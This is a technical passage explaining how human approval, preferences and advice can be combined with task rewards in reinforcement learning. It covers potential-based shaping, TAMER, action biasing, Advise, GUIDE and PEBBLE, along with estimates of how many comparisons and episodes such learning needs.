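where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs from one action to another. The agent has to add Φ(s, a) back whenever it chooses a move.

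When the robot is five squares from the door, stepping forward has a potential of 3 and stepping back has a potential of 0. The true values of the two moves are 15 and 13, but the robot learns 12 and 13. If it acted on those learned values, it would step back. Adding the potentials to the learned values restores the true ones.

The advice helps at the beginning, though it cancels out in the end. When all the learned values are zero, the potentials alone determine which action the agent ranks highest, and experience gradually overrides them. Knox and Stone note that look-ahead advice is equivalent to adding the trainer's predicted approval to the action values, both when the agent chooses actions and when it learns. This holds only if the sets of states and actions are finite and the agent's choices depend only on the differences between values. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*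 (2022) extends this kind of advice to continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies.

Look-ahead advice treats the trainer's signal as a potential. Anna Harutyunyan, Sam Devlin and colleagues (2015) wanted to deliver an arbitrary signal as a reward and still keep the guarantee. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, learns a second action-value function Φ for the negative of the advice. Once the agent has learned it,

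Φ(s, a) = −R_advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

which rearranges to γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R_advice(s, a). The agent receives exactly the advice, in the form of a potential difference. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that if Φ started at zero, the agent could act on its learned values without any correction, because only the initial potential would be left over after the terms cancelled.

This looks doubtful, because if the shaping reward ends up equal to the trainer's praise, the robot should have as much incentive to pace as before. Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error. The agent chooses a move at every time step, and the sum from time t onwards leaves −Φ_t(s, a), where Φ_t is the potential at time t. The initial potential is therefore the right correction only for the first move.

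They confirmed this on a two-by-two grid, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Without the correction, the agent never settled on the best policy, even when it began by choosing half its moves at random. Adding back the current potential allowed it to do so. When the advice was good, however, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

The reason is that steady praise makes the potential Φ more and more negative. Suppose an action's potential was −1 when the agent learned from it and has since fallen to −3. The learned value contains a bonus of about 1, but the correction subtracts 3, so the praised action looks about 2 points worse than it is.

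The remedy that Behboudian and colleagues propose, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the task reward alone. The agent learns one set of action values from the task reward and another from the advice. It picks the action with the highest value of

Q_task(s, a) + ξ · Q_advice(s, a)

and ξ falls in equal steps from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. In their tests the agent learned faster with good advice, on the small grid, a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task. On the small grid it also found the best policy despite bad advice.

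The guarantee comes from switching the advice off, and someone has to decide when. Behboudian and colleagues tuned the schedule to the quality of the advice, removing bad advice after about 5 episodes and good advice after about 50. But a designer who knew the advice was bad wouldn't use it. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same objection, that a fixed schedule can waste effort on bad advice and cut good advice short.

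Another option is to give a bonus and subtract it later in the same episode. Bahrpeyma describes a 2024 method by Forbes and colleagues that preserves the optimal policies if the subtractions cancel every bonus by the end of the episode and never depend on what happens afterwards. They developed it for bonuses that reward curiosity, but the principle would also apply to a trainer's praise.

### Using learned judgements as potentials

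A reward model fitted to comparisons gives each state or action a score, which designers can use as a potential. The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, but the model changes as new answers arrive. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change during learning. The added reward becomes γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s), which scores each state using the potential in use when the agent is there, so neighbouring terms still cancel.

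Many modern algorithms store past moves and learn from them repeatedly, which makes it harder to keep the scores consistent. Bahrpeyma warns that combining an old score for the first state with a new score for the second breaks the cancellation. Rescoring both states with the current model is valid for any one version of the model, but each update then slightly changes the agent's learning problem.

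Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, take the rescoring approach. They use a small vision-language model instead of people to judge which of two images shows a robot arm closer to its goal. They fit a Bradley-Terry model to these judgments, map its output to between 0 and 0.9, and use the result as the potential. The limit of 0.9 keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the agent is still rewarded for the step into the goal.

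Müller and Kudenko compared using a preference model as a potential with adding the output of a similar model directly to the task reward. In two of five simulated tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave, both methods helped about equally. In the other three, pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch, direct addition interfered with learning, while the potential improved on the task reward alone. Müller and Kudenko attribute the interference to labelling errors. Label accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because direct addition helped with the window, where only 55% of the labels were right, and interfered with the burner, where about 70% were. Each result is based on only five training runs.

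In another test, in which the agent had to open a door, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a scripted teacher and flipped a set share of its answers. When most labels were wrong, the agent tended to learn more slowly at first. Even when every label was wrong, it eventually learned the task and did better than with the sparse task reward alone, possibly because the misleading signal made it explore more.

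Strict invariance can also slow learning. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021) gives the example of an agent that reaches the right place, fails to pick up a flag there, and wanders off. Under potential-based shaping, the penalty for leaving exactly cancels the bonus for arriving, so the agent learns nothing about which way to go next time.

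A weaker guarantee requires the agent to end up in the same final states as it would without the added reward, but lets it take a different route. The guarantee applies to tasks where the agent earns 1 point for every step it spends at the goal. On other steps, designers can give any reward up to a ceiling Δ, which must be below 1, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1. If Δ is 0.5 and the agent can reach the goal within ten steps and stay there, a discount factor above 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.93, is enough. In a simulated box-pushing task, some agents succeeded consistently after about 300 episodes with this method, while none did with potential-based shaping or no shaping.

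Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, make a similar compromise for language models that carry out long tasks in simulated households and science laboratories. A pretrained model estimates the agent's progress against a list of milestones, and they convert the estimate into a potential between 0 and 1. In their tests, models averaged 92.5% accuracy at identifying which of two situations was further along.

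Zhao and colleagues multiply the discount factor by a second number ρ, between 0 and 1, when computing returns. At ρ = 1 the intermediate potentials cancel as usual. Below 1 they add to the return, and the potential of the situation k steps ahead has a weight of γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)^(k−1), so an agent that makes progress early scores higher than one that makes the same progress late. Success rates were higher than with training on final outcomes alone in every configuration they tested, but the standard proof that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged no longer applies.

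### When the guarantee defeats the purpose

All these methods try to keep the feedback from changing the agent's final behavior, but feedback that reflects a real preference is meant to change that behavior.

Suppose the person in the corridor does mind the close pass, and the designers express this by giving the square beside that person a potential of −5. The robot loses 5 points on entering the square and gets them back on leaving. The close pass still totals 10 and the passage 6, so the robot drives straight past at any λ. No other potential would change this, because the potential adds the same total to every route from the start to the door. Even if two routes were equally quick and people preferred one of them, the shaped rewards would leave them tied.

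Fading the advice out, as Behboudian and colleagues do, erases a preference just as surely. Training often stops before an agent finds the best policy, so a considerate habit might survive for a while, but more training would tend to remove it.

The robot arm learned to open a door even with entirely wrong labels, which couldn't change its goal. That is reassuring if the labels are meant as hints about progress, but it also means that even perfectly accurate labels that favored opening the door gently couldn't have made gentleness part of the goal.

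Designers who receive both kinds of feedback could put judgements about progress into a potential and judgements about how the agent behaves along the way into the weighted sum, but they would need to know which kind each judgement was. A button press or a choice between two clips doesn't show this unless the person also gives a reason. The reason tags that Nayak and colleagues collected in their off-road tests might help, since "shorter path" is mostly about progress and "safe clearance" is mostly about behaviour along the way.

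## Combining a trainer's approval with the task reward

Designers can add a trainer's approval to the reward, or use it to adjust the agent's estimates of each action's value or its choice of actions. Knox and Stone compared these options between 2010 and 2012, starting from TAMER, their framework in which an agent learns from approval alone.

### How TAMER learns

A TAMER agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It predicts approval with a model, Ĥ(s, a), which it fits to the trainer's button presses after estimating which recent actions each press refers to.

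In mountain car, a standard test task, a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can climb one of them. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a trainer to judge each action. Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer's press comes 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the action it refers to, with every delay in that range equally likely. Suppose the last four actions began 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 seconds before a press. The most recent gets no credit because it began less than 0.2 seconds before the press. The one before it gets 25% of the credit, and the two earliest get 37.5% each.

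Fitting the model is then ordinary regression. In the original version, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. The program combines the features of the credited actions in the proportions above and compares its prediction for the combination with the trainer's actual press. If it predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The agent doesn't need to try random actions, because repeated criticism lowers the prediction for an action until another action has a higher one.

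Agents learn quickly this way. Nine people trained agents to play *Tetris*, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. One method that learned from the game's score needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. But the best methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after 3,000 to 5,000 games. In mountain car, agents taught by 19 trainers outperformed a well-tuned reinforcement learning algorithm for about five episodes before it caught up.

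TAMER learns fast because each press labels a recent action, so the agent doesn't have to work out which of many earlier moves led to a distant reward. It levels off because the agent never receives the task reward, so it can only be as good as the trainer's judgement. Trainers make mistakes, get bored and settle for too little. Most of the *Tetris* trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

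The algorithm was also partly responsible for the low ceiling on scores. Knox and Stone mention in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* that a later version scored five to ten times as high, though they describe this as anecdotal. That would still be fewer than 700 lines.

### Four techniques that worked

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get TAMER's fast start without its low ceiling. They took approval models that people had already trained, froze them, and used them to help SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that learns action values from the task reward. (The λ in its name has nothing to do with the weight on the human term.) After each move, the core of the algorithm is the update

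Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracketed term measures how much better or worse the move turned out than the agent expected, and α sets how far the agent revises its estimate. Four of the eight tested ways of including Ĥ worked well. The weight β sets the strength of the trainer's influence.

| Technique | Rule | Choice of action | Value update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′ = R + βĤ(s, a) | Unchanged | Uses R′ instead of R |
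| Q augmentation | Q′ = Q + βĤ(s, a) | Uses Q′ | Uses Q′ inside the bracket |
| Action biasing | Take the action with the highest Q + βĤ(s, a) | Changed | Unchanged |
| Control sharing | With probability β, capped at 1, take the action with the highest Ĥ | Changed | Unchanged |

The weight shrinks by 2% after every episode, except in Q augmentation, where it stays fixed.

The pacing robot shows why it matters where the trainer's approval enters the calculation. Five squares from the door, a step forward is worth 15 points of task reward and a step back 13. If the trainer gives 3 points for stepping forward and β is 1, a robot using action biasing compares 18 with 13 and steps forward. It doesn't add up praise over time, so it gains nothing by going back to earn it again.

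Suppose instead that the trainer mistakenly praises the step back on this one square. Under action biasing, stepping forward now scores 15 and stepping back scores 16, so the robot steps back, then forward, and returns to the same square. It loses 2 points of task reward on each circuit, and with full-sized updates this loss soon lowers the learned value of stepping back from 13 to 11. Adding the praise brings the total to 14, less than the 15 for stepping forward, so the robot moves on. Under reward shaping, the same circuit earns 3 points of mistaken praise and 3 of deserved praise and loses 2 of task reward, so the robot gains 4 points each time and has an incentive to keep circling.

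The other four techniques helped less or did harm. In three of them, Knox and Stone gave Ĥ to the agent as an extra input, used it to set the starting values, and offered "do what the trainer would like best" as an extra action. The fourth used the highest predicted approval in each state as a potential. It is covered by the theorem that guarantees the best policy stays the same, but it had the least influence of the eight. They suggest that a trainer's approval mostly shows which action is better in a given situation, and gives little information about which situations are better.

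The agent's starting values also made a large difference. SARSA(λ) alone did best when every value started at 0, which is too optimistic in a task where each step gives a reward of −1. Values could then only fall as the agent tried things, so the actions the trainer steered it towards soon looked worse than the ones it had never tried. Starting at about −120, roughly the total reward of a decent policy, largely removed this problem. With that setting, most of the techniques that beat SARSA(λ) after 500 episodes were still ahead when SARSA(λ) had 1,000. The trainer's help had apparently led the agent to a better policy as well as speeding up its learning.

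### Mountain car and cart pole

In their 2012 experiments, Knox and Stone repeated the mountain car test with the four successful techniques and added cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole on it. Each mountain car condition had at least 40 runs of 500 episodes. Mountain car used two approval models, one from the best of 19 trainers and one from a trainer near the middle of the group. Cart pole runs lasted 150 episodes and used a single model, which one of the researchers had trained.

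A technique succeeded fully if it beat both SARSA(λ) alone and the TAMER agent alone, on total reward over the run and on reward at the end. Action biasing and control sharing succeeded fully in both tasks. In mountain car, Q augmentation and reward shaping, which adds Ĥ to the reward, beat SARSA(λ) on both measures and beat TAMER at the end of the run. In cart pole, Q augmentation succeeded fully but earned significantly less than action biasing and control sharing, while reward shaping made no significant difference, even at the best weight β tested. Action biasing and control sharing were also the easiest to tune, since they worked over wider ranges of β.

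Knox and Stone concluded that a technique performs better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it interferes with the value update. Reward shaping is meant to guide exploration, but it does so only after the altered reward has changed the learned values, which makes them less accurate for the task. Q augmentation affects both the choice of action and the value update, and its performance fell in between.

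The pattern is neat, but another explanation fits it too. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, point out that reward shaping splits the learned value into two sums, one of future task reward and one of future approval:

Q = Q_task + Q_Ĥ

Both sums normally use the same discount factor, at or near 1. If the discount factor for approval is 0, the second sum reduces to the immediate prediction Ĥ(s, a), and picking the action with the highest total is action biasing. Reward shaping and action biasing are therefore the two ends of a range. Reward shaping may do badly because it adds up approval over too long a period, and a smaller discount factor for approval might fix this while still adding approval to the reward. The 2012 experiments compared only the two ends of the range.

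The two tasks were also small. The state in mountain car is two numbers, position and speed, and the agent has three actions. The experiments used one learning algorithm with hand-designed features for both tasks, and none of the approval models came from a poor trainer. The results are decent evidence that adding approval to the reward is a risky default, but not that the same ranking would hold for a robot with a camera, or even for another algorithm.

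All of these tests also scored the agent on task reward, which is appropriate when approval serves as guidance. If the trainer's wishes are part of the goal, action biasing looks much worse. The corridor with the 10-move close pass and the 14-move passage shows why, if the passage branches off at the start and the trainer takes away 5 points only when the robot moves next to the person. With the weighted sum at λ = 1, the robot takes the passage because it accounts for the later criticism before it sets off. With action biasing at β = 1, it doesn't account for later criticism, so it drives forward. Just before reaching the person, it compares 14 − 5 = 9 for continuing with 2 for turning round, so it continues. It would take the passage only if the trainer criticised its first move forward, before it was next to the person.

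### A trainer who can step in at any time

The techniques so far use a finished approval model, but a trainer might prefer to let the agent practise and intervene only when it goes wrong. A single weight that shrinks after every episode doesn't suit this, because it may be close to zero by the time the trainer intervenes. It also gives the approval model as much influence in situations the trainer has never judged as in those where they have just corrected the agent.

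Knox and Stone therefore made the weight depend on where training had recently happened. The program describes each situation by features, such as overlapping regions of position and speed, and keeps a trace between 0 and 1 for each feature. During training, the traces of the active features rise, up to the limit of 1. At all other times, every trace decays. The weight for the current situation is

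β = c × (average of the traces, weighted by how active each feature is now)

where c is a constant, set to 100 for action biasing in mountain car. If the trainer has just been working on similar situations, the average might be 0.9 and β would be 90. In a part of the task that the trainer hasn't touched lately, it might be 0.05, for a β of 5. When the trainer leaves for good, β falls towards zero everywhere and the task reward takes over.

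In the 2011 version, two of the researchers trained mountain car agents for ten episodes, starting after 0, 20 or 60 episodes of independent practice. Action biasing performed significantly better than SARSA(λ) at every starting point. Reward shaping improved performance while the trainer was present, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes after the trainer left and took about 100 more to recover. Knox, Setapen and Stone attribute the collapse to the way the algorithm builds new value estimates from old ones, which kept spreading the sum of predicted approval after training had stopped.

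Some of the approval models from these sessions were so flawed that an agent following them alone would have looped forever from certain starting positions. These flaws did no visible harm under action biasing. Agents with these models averaged −99 to −103 points per episode, while the rest averaged −98 to −104. The reason may be the same as for the robot that escapes mistaken praise because each circuit reduces its total task reward.

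The 2012 experiments tested action biasing and control sharing in both tasks. Both methods earned more reward than SARSA(λ) in every condition, almost twice as much in the weakest case. But the trainer was a researcher, and each condition had only three runs, so these differences are not statistically reliable.

### Feedback as evidence about the right action

All four techniques need a value for each button press in points of task reward. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) avoids setting that value by hand. Its algorithm, Advise, treats the trainer's "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best.

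Suppose each label is correct with probability C. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels that an action has received in a given state. The probability that the action is a best one is then

P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 80%, two give 94% and three give 98%. With C at 0.55, three give only 65%. If exactly one action is best in each state, labels on the other actions are also evidence, and the probability that action a is best is proportional to C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions).

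Advise combines this with the agent's own experience. The agent runs a version of Q-learning that keeps a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single estimate, so it can also calculate how likely each action is to be the best. Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales the products to add up to 1. If experience gives stepping forward a 30% chance of being best and stepping back 70%, one "right" for stepping forward at C = 0.8 raises its chance to 63%, and a second raises it to 87%.

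A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, objected that counting labels turns them into values after all. The algebra supports the reviewer. The formula for a single best action multiplies the agent's own probability for each action by

(C / (1 − C))^Δ

and on a logarithmic scale this adds Δ × log(C / (1 − C)) to the action's score. Advise is thus close to action biasing with a principled weight. A label from a trainer who is right 80% of the time counts for 1.39, while a label from one who is right 55% of the time counts for 0.20.

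Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*, on grids of 25 and 16 squares. A person marked the best action in every state beforehand, and a program used those marks to give feedback. In the ideal case, the program gave feedback every time and was always correct. It gave feedback only 10% of the time in the infrequent case, and was correct only 55% of the time in the unreliable case. In the moderate case, it gave feedback half the time and was correct 80% of the time. The scores cover 300 episodes, where 0 is the result for an agent learning without feedback and 1 is the most reward possible.

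| Teacher | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | *Pac-Man* | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ideal | *Frogger* | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Infrequent | *Pac-Man* | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Infrequent | *Frogger* | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Unreliable | *Pac-Man* | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
| Unreliable | *Frogger* | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
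| Moderate | *Pac-Man* | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| Moderate | *Frogger* | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Advise scored highest in six of the eight tests and never fell noticeably below the agent learning alone. However, the comparison favours Advise because Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C, but tuned the other techniques for the ideal teacher and kept those settings for the other teachers.

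The other three columns bear on Knox and Stone's ranking. Action biasing beat reward shaping in all eight tests, as they would expect, though often by less than the variation between runs. But control sharing came last every time, even though it doesn't change the value update, so their rule about interfering with updates can't fully explain the results. Under control sharing, some decisions depend entirely on the feedback, which hurts performance when 45% of the feedback is wrong.

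Advise also assumes that a trainer's mistakes are independent. The simulated teacher's mistakes were, but a person who misunderstands the task will repeat the same mistake. At C = 0.8, five identical wrong labels count as odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the labels are right, and the agent would need a lot of experience to overcome them.

### Deep networks and larger groups of trainers

These early systems needed hand-designed features or a table with an entry for every state, so they could not learn from images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced TAMER's weighted sum with a deep neural network and tested it on the Atari game *Bowling*. The state was the two latest screen images, or 51,200 numbers. Before training, they used images from random play to teach part of the network to compress these to 100 numbers. The program also stored all the feedback, about 1,000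 signals per session, and learned from it repeatedly, so the model kept improving between signals.

Nine people each trained a Deep TAMER agent for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. On average the agents outscored their trainers within 7 minutes, and six of the nine ended up better at the game than their trainers. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms also learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Deep TAMER still ignored the task reward, so it didn't address how to combine that reward with the trainer's approval.

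*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) brings back the task reward by adding it to the trainer's score at every step, with equal weight. The trainer scores every decision the agent makes by moving a mouse pointer over a continuous scale, rather than by pressing buttons. A second neural network learns to predict these scores and takes over when the trainer leaves. The team recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the algorithms or tasks, whereas most earlier studies had used fewer than ten people, often including the researchers.

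Each participant gave feedback for 10 minutes, and the agent then trained for another 10 minutes with the predicted scores. The tasks were a version of *Bowling*, a search for treasure in a maze, and a game of hide-and-seek, all with images as input. The agents succeeded up to 30% more often than agents trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning but no human feedback.

GUIDE thus succeeded with reward shaping, the weakest of the four techniques in Knox and Stone's experiments. The size of the rewards may have helped. In the maze tasks, the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for reaching its target, while the trainer's score lies between −1 and 1. Even constant full approval only cancels the step penalty, so the agent gains nothing by moving around just to collect approval. Episodes also stop after 15 seconds. The results show that adding the trainer's score to the task reward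 can help with ordinary trainers and image-based tasks. Zhang, Ji and colleagues compared GUIDE with a version of Deep TAMER and with two algorithms that used no human feedback, but not with action biasing or policy shaping, so another way of combining approval and reward might have helped more.

GUIDE also depends on how well the second network imitates the trainer, because the predicted scores don't fade out as β does. The network learns by regression on the raw scores, so it treats a 0.6 in the first minute the same as a 0.6 in the tenth. A trainer whose standards rise as the agent improves will break that assumption. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) keeps the live scoring but converts the scores into preferences and learns from those. If a trainer scores one moment 0.6 and another soon after 0.2, the preference records only that the first was better, which is true whether the trainer is strict or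 generous that day.

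## Why learning preferences from scratch takes many episodes

Learning from scratch means fitting the whole reward from human feedback, with no prior reward and no earlier feedback data. The robot in the corridor would have to learn from people's answers both that it should go to the door and how much room to leave when it passes somebody. Researchers have used from 50 to 50,000 comparisons to teach an agent one behaviour this way, and the agent also needs a lot of practice.

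### Two separate costs

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) distinguish the practice from the human work in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sample complexity is the number of times the agent interacts with its environment, and query complexity is the number of times the program asks a person for a judgement. If a robot makes 1,000 deliveries while somebody compares 50 pairs of clips, it has used 1,000 episodes and 50 judgements.

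Depending on the task, running the agent can take more or fewer resources than labelling its behaviour. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of computing cost about $25 and five hours of labelling would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. An agent needs thousands of hours of play to learn such games well, but simulated play is cheap. A physical robot that makes ten decisions a second would take nearly 14 hours to complete 500,000 steps, and somebody would have to return it to the start after each episode.

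The number of human answers and the number of episodes needed also affect each other. With few answers, the reward model is wrong in many situations, and the agent learns habits that it later needs more episodes to unlearn. An agent that learns slowly can also use up human answers while improving little. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, make this argument against older learning algorithms that discard experience after using it once. PEBBLE, their system for learning from comparisons, stores all the agent's experience and reuses it.

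### How much one answer can reveal

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, enough to rule out half the remaining possibilities. (Allowing ties raises the limit to 1.58 bits.) Suppose the designers already know that people's wishes depend on ten features, such as the robot's speed and its distance from the person, and that each feature has one of ten levels of importance. That makes 10¹⁰ candidate rewards. Halving this number 33 times leaves slightly more than one, so singling out the right candidate takes at least 34 perfect answers.

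Mistakes raise the number. If each answer is wrong with probability p, it carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

When 10% of answers are wrong, each answer provides 0.53 bits of information, and the program needs about 63 answers. When people choose the better clip only 73% of the time, each answer provides 0.16 bits, and the program needs about 208.

These figures assume that every question splits the remaining candidates evenly. If the program can already predict an answer with 95% confidence, that answer adds only 0.29 bits on average, even if the judge never makes mistakes. At that rate, it would take 116 answers. Better questions can reduce that number, but not below 34.

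A neural reward model normally isn't given a list of ten features. The worst case is a table with a separate reward for each move in each square. The corridor has 33 squares and four moves, so the table has 132 entries. With ten possible levels per entry, the minimum rises to 439 perfect answers. If the person might be standing in any of the other 32 squares, the table needs 4,224 entries and the minimum is 14,032 answers.

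A neural network falls between the list and the table. It tends to give similar rewards in similar situations, so it doesn't have to learn every entry separately, but it does have to learn which similarities matter. PEBBLE's reward model has three layers of 256 units, with more than 130,000 weights, and in some tests Lee and colleagues trained it on only 400 comparisons. The comparisons don't have to determine every weight, because many settings of the weights produce almost the same reward. But 400 comparisons carry at most 400 bits, so very different settings can fit all of them and still give different rewards to clips that nobody has judged.

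Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by training several networks, each on about 63% of the answers people had given, and checking each network's predictions against the remaining 37%.

### Working out which moment mattered

Suppose someone compares two ten-move clips and prefers the one in which the robot keeps its distance from a person over the one in which it passes close by. The reward model can fit this choice by subtracting 5 points for the one move beside the person, or half a point for each of the ten moves in the close-pass clip. Both give that clip the same total, so they fit the choice equally well. But the second also penalises the harmless moves before and after the pass. Ruling it out requires other comparisons, with clips that contain some of those moves and not others.

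Shorter clips show more precisely which moment a person is judging, but each answer covers less behavior. Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed many more comparisons with single frames to match the results from clips of one or two seconds. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. People needed some time just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, while for longer clips the time to judge rose in proportion to length. The team chose the shortest clips for which this proportional relationship held.

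Lee and colleagues also found that clips worked better than single steps for teaching a four-legged robot to walk. Both teams used scripted teachers, which don't need context to evaluate a clip. Longer clips therefore probably help by covering more behaviour, as well as by being easier for people to follow.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how many runs an agent needs when it learns from a fixed record in which each run has a single overall score instead of a reward at every step. If runs last H steps and the agent's expected return must come within ε of the best possible, it needs on the order of H⁴/ε² runs, and no algorithm can do substantially better. Doubling the length of a run multiplies the number needed by 16, or by 4 if ε doubles too.

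Ren and Xie find that having only one label per run adds a factor of H, and they prove that this factor is unavoidable. Their proof uses an example with only two actions and deterministic transitions, so the difficulty doesn't come from exploring or from learning how the environment works. When people compare whole runs instead of scoring them, the guarantee depends on H in the same way, apart from constants that depend on how people choose.

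The problem is much worse when a run counts as a success only if every step succeeds, because a failed run doesn't show which step went wrong. Ren and Xie show that any algorithm learning from a fixed record may need on the order of 2^H runs, where H is the number of steps. That is about 1,000 runs for ten steps and a million for twenty.

### Getting clips worth judging

At the start of training, the agent does almost nothing that people can usefully judge. A robot that moves at random takes an average of 60 moves to get halfway down the corridor, where the person is standing, and 220 to reach the door, assuming the person doesn't block its way. Most early clips would therefore show the robot near the start, and however many of them judges compared, their choices wouldn't show what they think of it passing close to the person.

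PEBBLE deals with this by having the agent explore before anybody answers a question. For its first 10,000 steps, the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

exploration reward = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states)

In the corridor, this exploration phase would draw the robot away from familiar squares, past the person and on to the door, so the first clips would show behavior worth comparing. Lee and colleagues also added the phase to the older method of Christiano and colleagues, and results improved on two walking tasks. Such exploration is better suited to a simulator than to a building with people in it, because the robot could collide with someone in seeking new experiences.

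Exploration alone isn't enough, because an improving agent still reaches situations that nobody has judged, as in *Pong*. Learning the whole reward before training the agent is also difficult without a good existing dataset. Wang and colleagues point out that collecting suitable clips is then an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

People therefore have to keep answering questions while the agent trains. Christiano and colleagues asked less often as training went on, about halving the rate each time the number of steps doubled. Uneven labelling seems to have caused trouble. One simulated robot made irregular progress because a contractor departed from the schedule, and the team suspected that bursts of labelling in Atari games had limited the answers to a narrow range of situations. In the B-Pref benchmark, however, Lee and colleagues compared steady, decreasing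 and increasing schedules with the same total number of questions and found no big difference on most tasks. They used a scripted teacher that never made mistakes or fell behind.

Each new batch of answers also changes the reward, so the rewards stored with the agent's past experience go out of date. PEBBLE recalculates all of them whenever it refits the reward model. This greatly improved results on the four-legged walking task, and the exploration phase improved them further.

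### What people are judging

The standard model assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip, but they may be judging something else, such as how good the decisions were.

Suppose the robot is five squares from the door and loses the usual 1 point for each move. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other it takes two steps away. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will split evenly between them. Almost anyone would pick the first. Knox and colleagues use a similar pair of clips to motivate a different model, based on regret, which is the amount a clip's decisions lose compared with the best possible ones:

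P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

The steps towards the door waste no moves, and each step away wastes two, so the regrets are 0 and 4. The model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip. If nothing in the environment is random and both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the episode, the two models make the same predictions. Their predictions differ on short clips, which most researchers show people.

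In tests with human answers, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the regret model described people's choices better than the standard summed-reward model, and that rewards learned with it led to better performance. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) adds that comparisons identify the reward better under the regret model. If people do judge by regret, fitting a summed-reward model to their answers gives the wrong reward, however many answers are collected. This error isn't always harmful because, as noted earlier, the model learns the optimal advantage, which favours the same behaviour as the true reward when nothing else is added to it.

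The regret model is harder to use, however, because calculating the regret of a clip requires finding the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward, which is a reinforcement learning problem in itself. The 2022 work left deep networks for future research. The model also assumes that judges can recognise a good decision, which is reasonable when they are judging a robot in a corridor but less so when they are judging a four-legged robot learning to balance.

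### Budgets in published experiments

Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues typically took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. The table estimates the human time for each budget at 3 seconds per comparison, including budgets for scripted teachers, which answer instantly. Meta-World is a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

| Experiment | Judge | Comparisons | Time at 3 seconds each |
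|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, eight simulated robot tasks | Mostly contractors | 700 per task | 35 minutes |
| Same work, seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 per game | 4.6 hours |
| Same work, backflips | Researchers | 900 | 45 minutes |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE), three walking and running tasks | Scripted teacher | 400 to 1,400 | 20 to 70 minutes |
| Same work, four Meta-World tasks | Scripted teacher | 2,500 to 10,000 | 2 to 8 hours |
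| Same work, two other Meta-World tasks | Scripted teacher | 25,000 to 50,000 | 21 to 42 hours |
| Same work, backflips | Researchers | 50 | 2.5 minutes |

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on 700 human answers that nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across the robot tasks. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 answers. In *Q\*bert*, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the driving game *Enduro*, the agent did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. Each of these results with human judges comes from a single training run.

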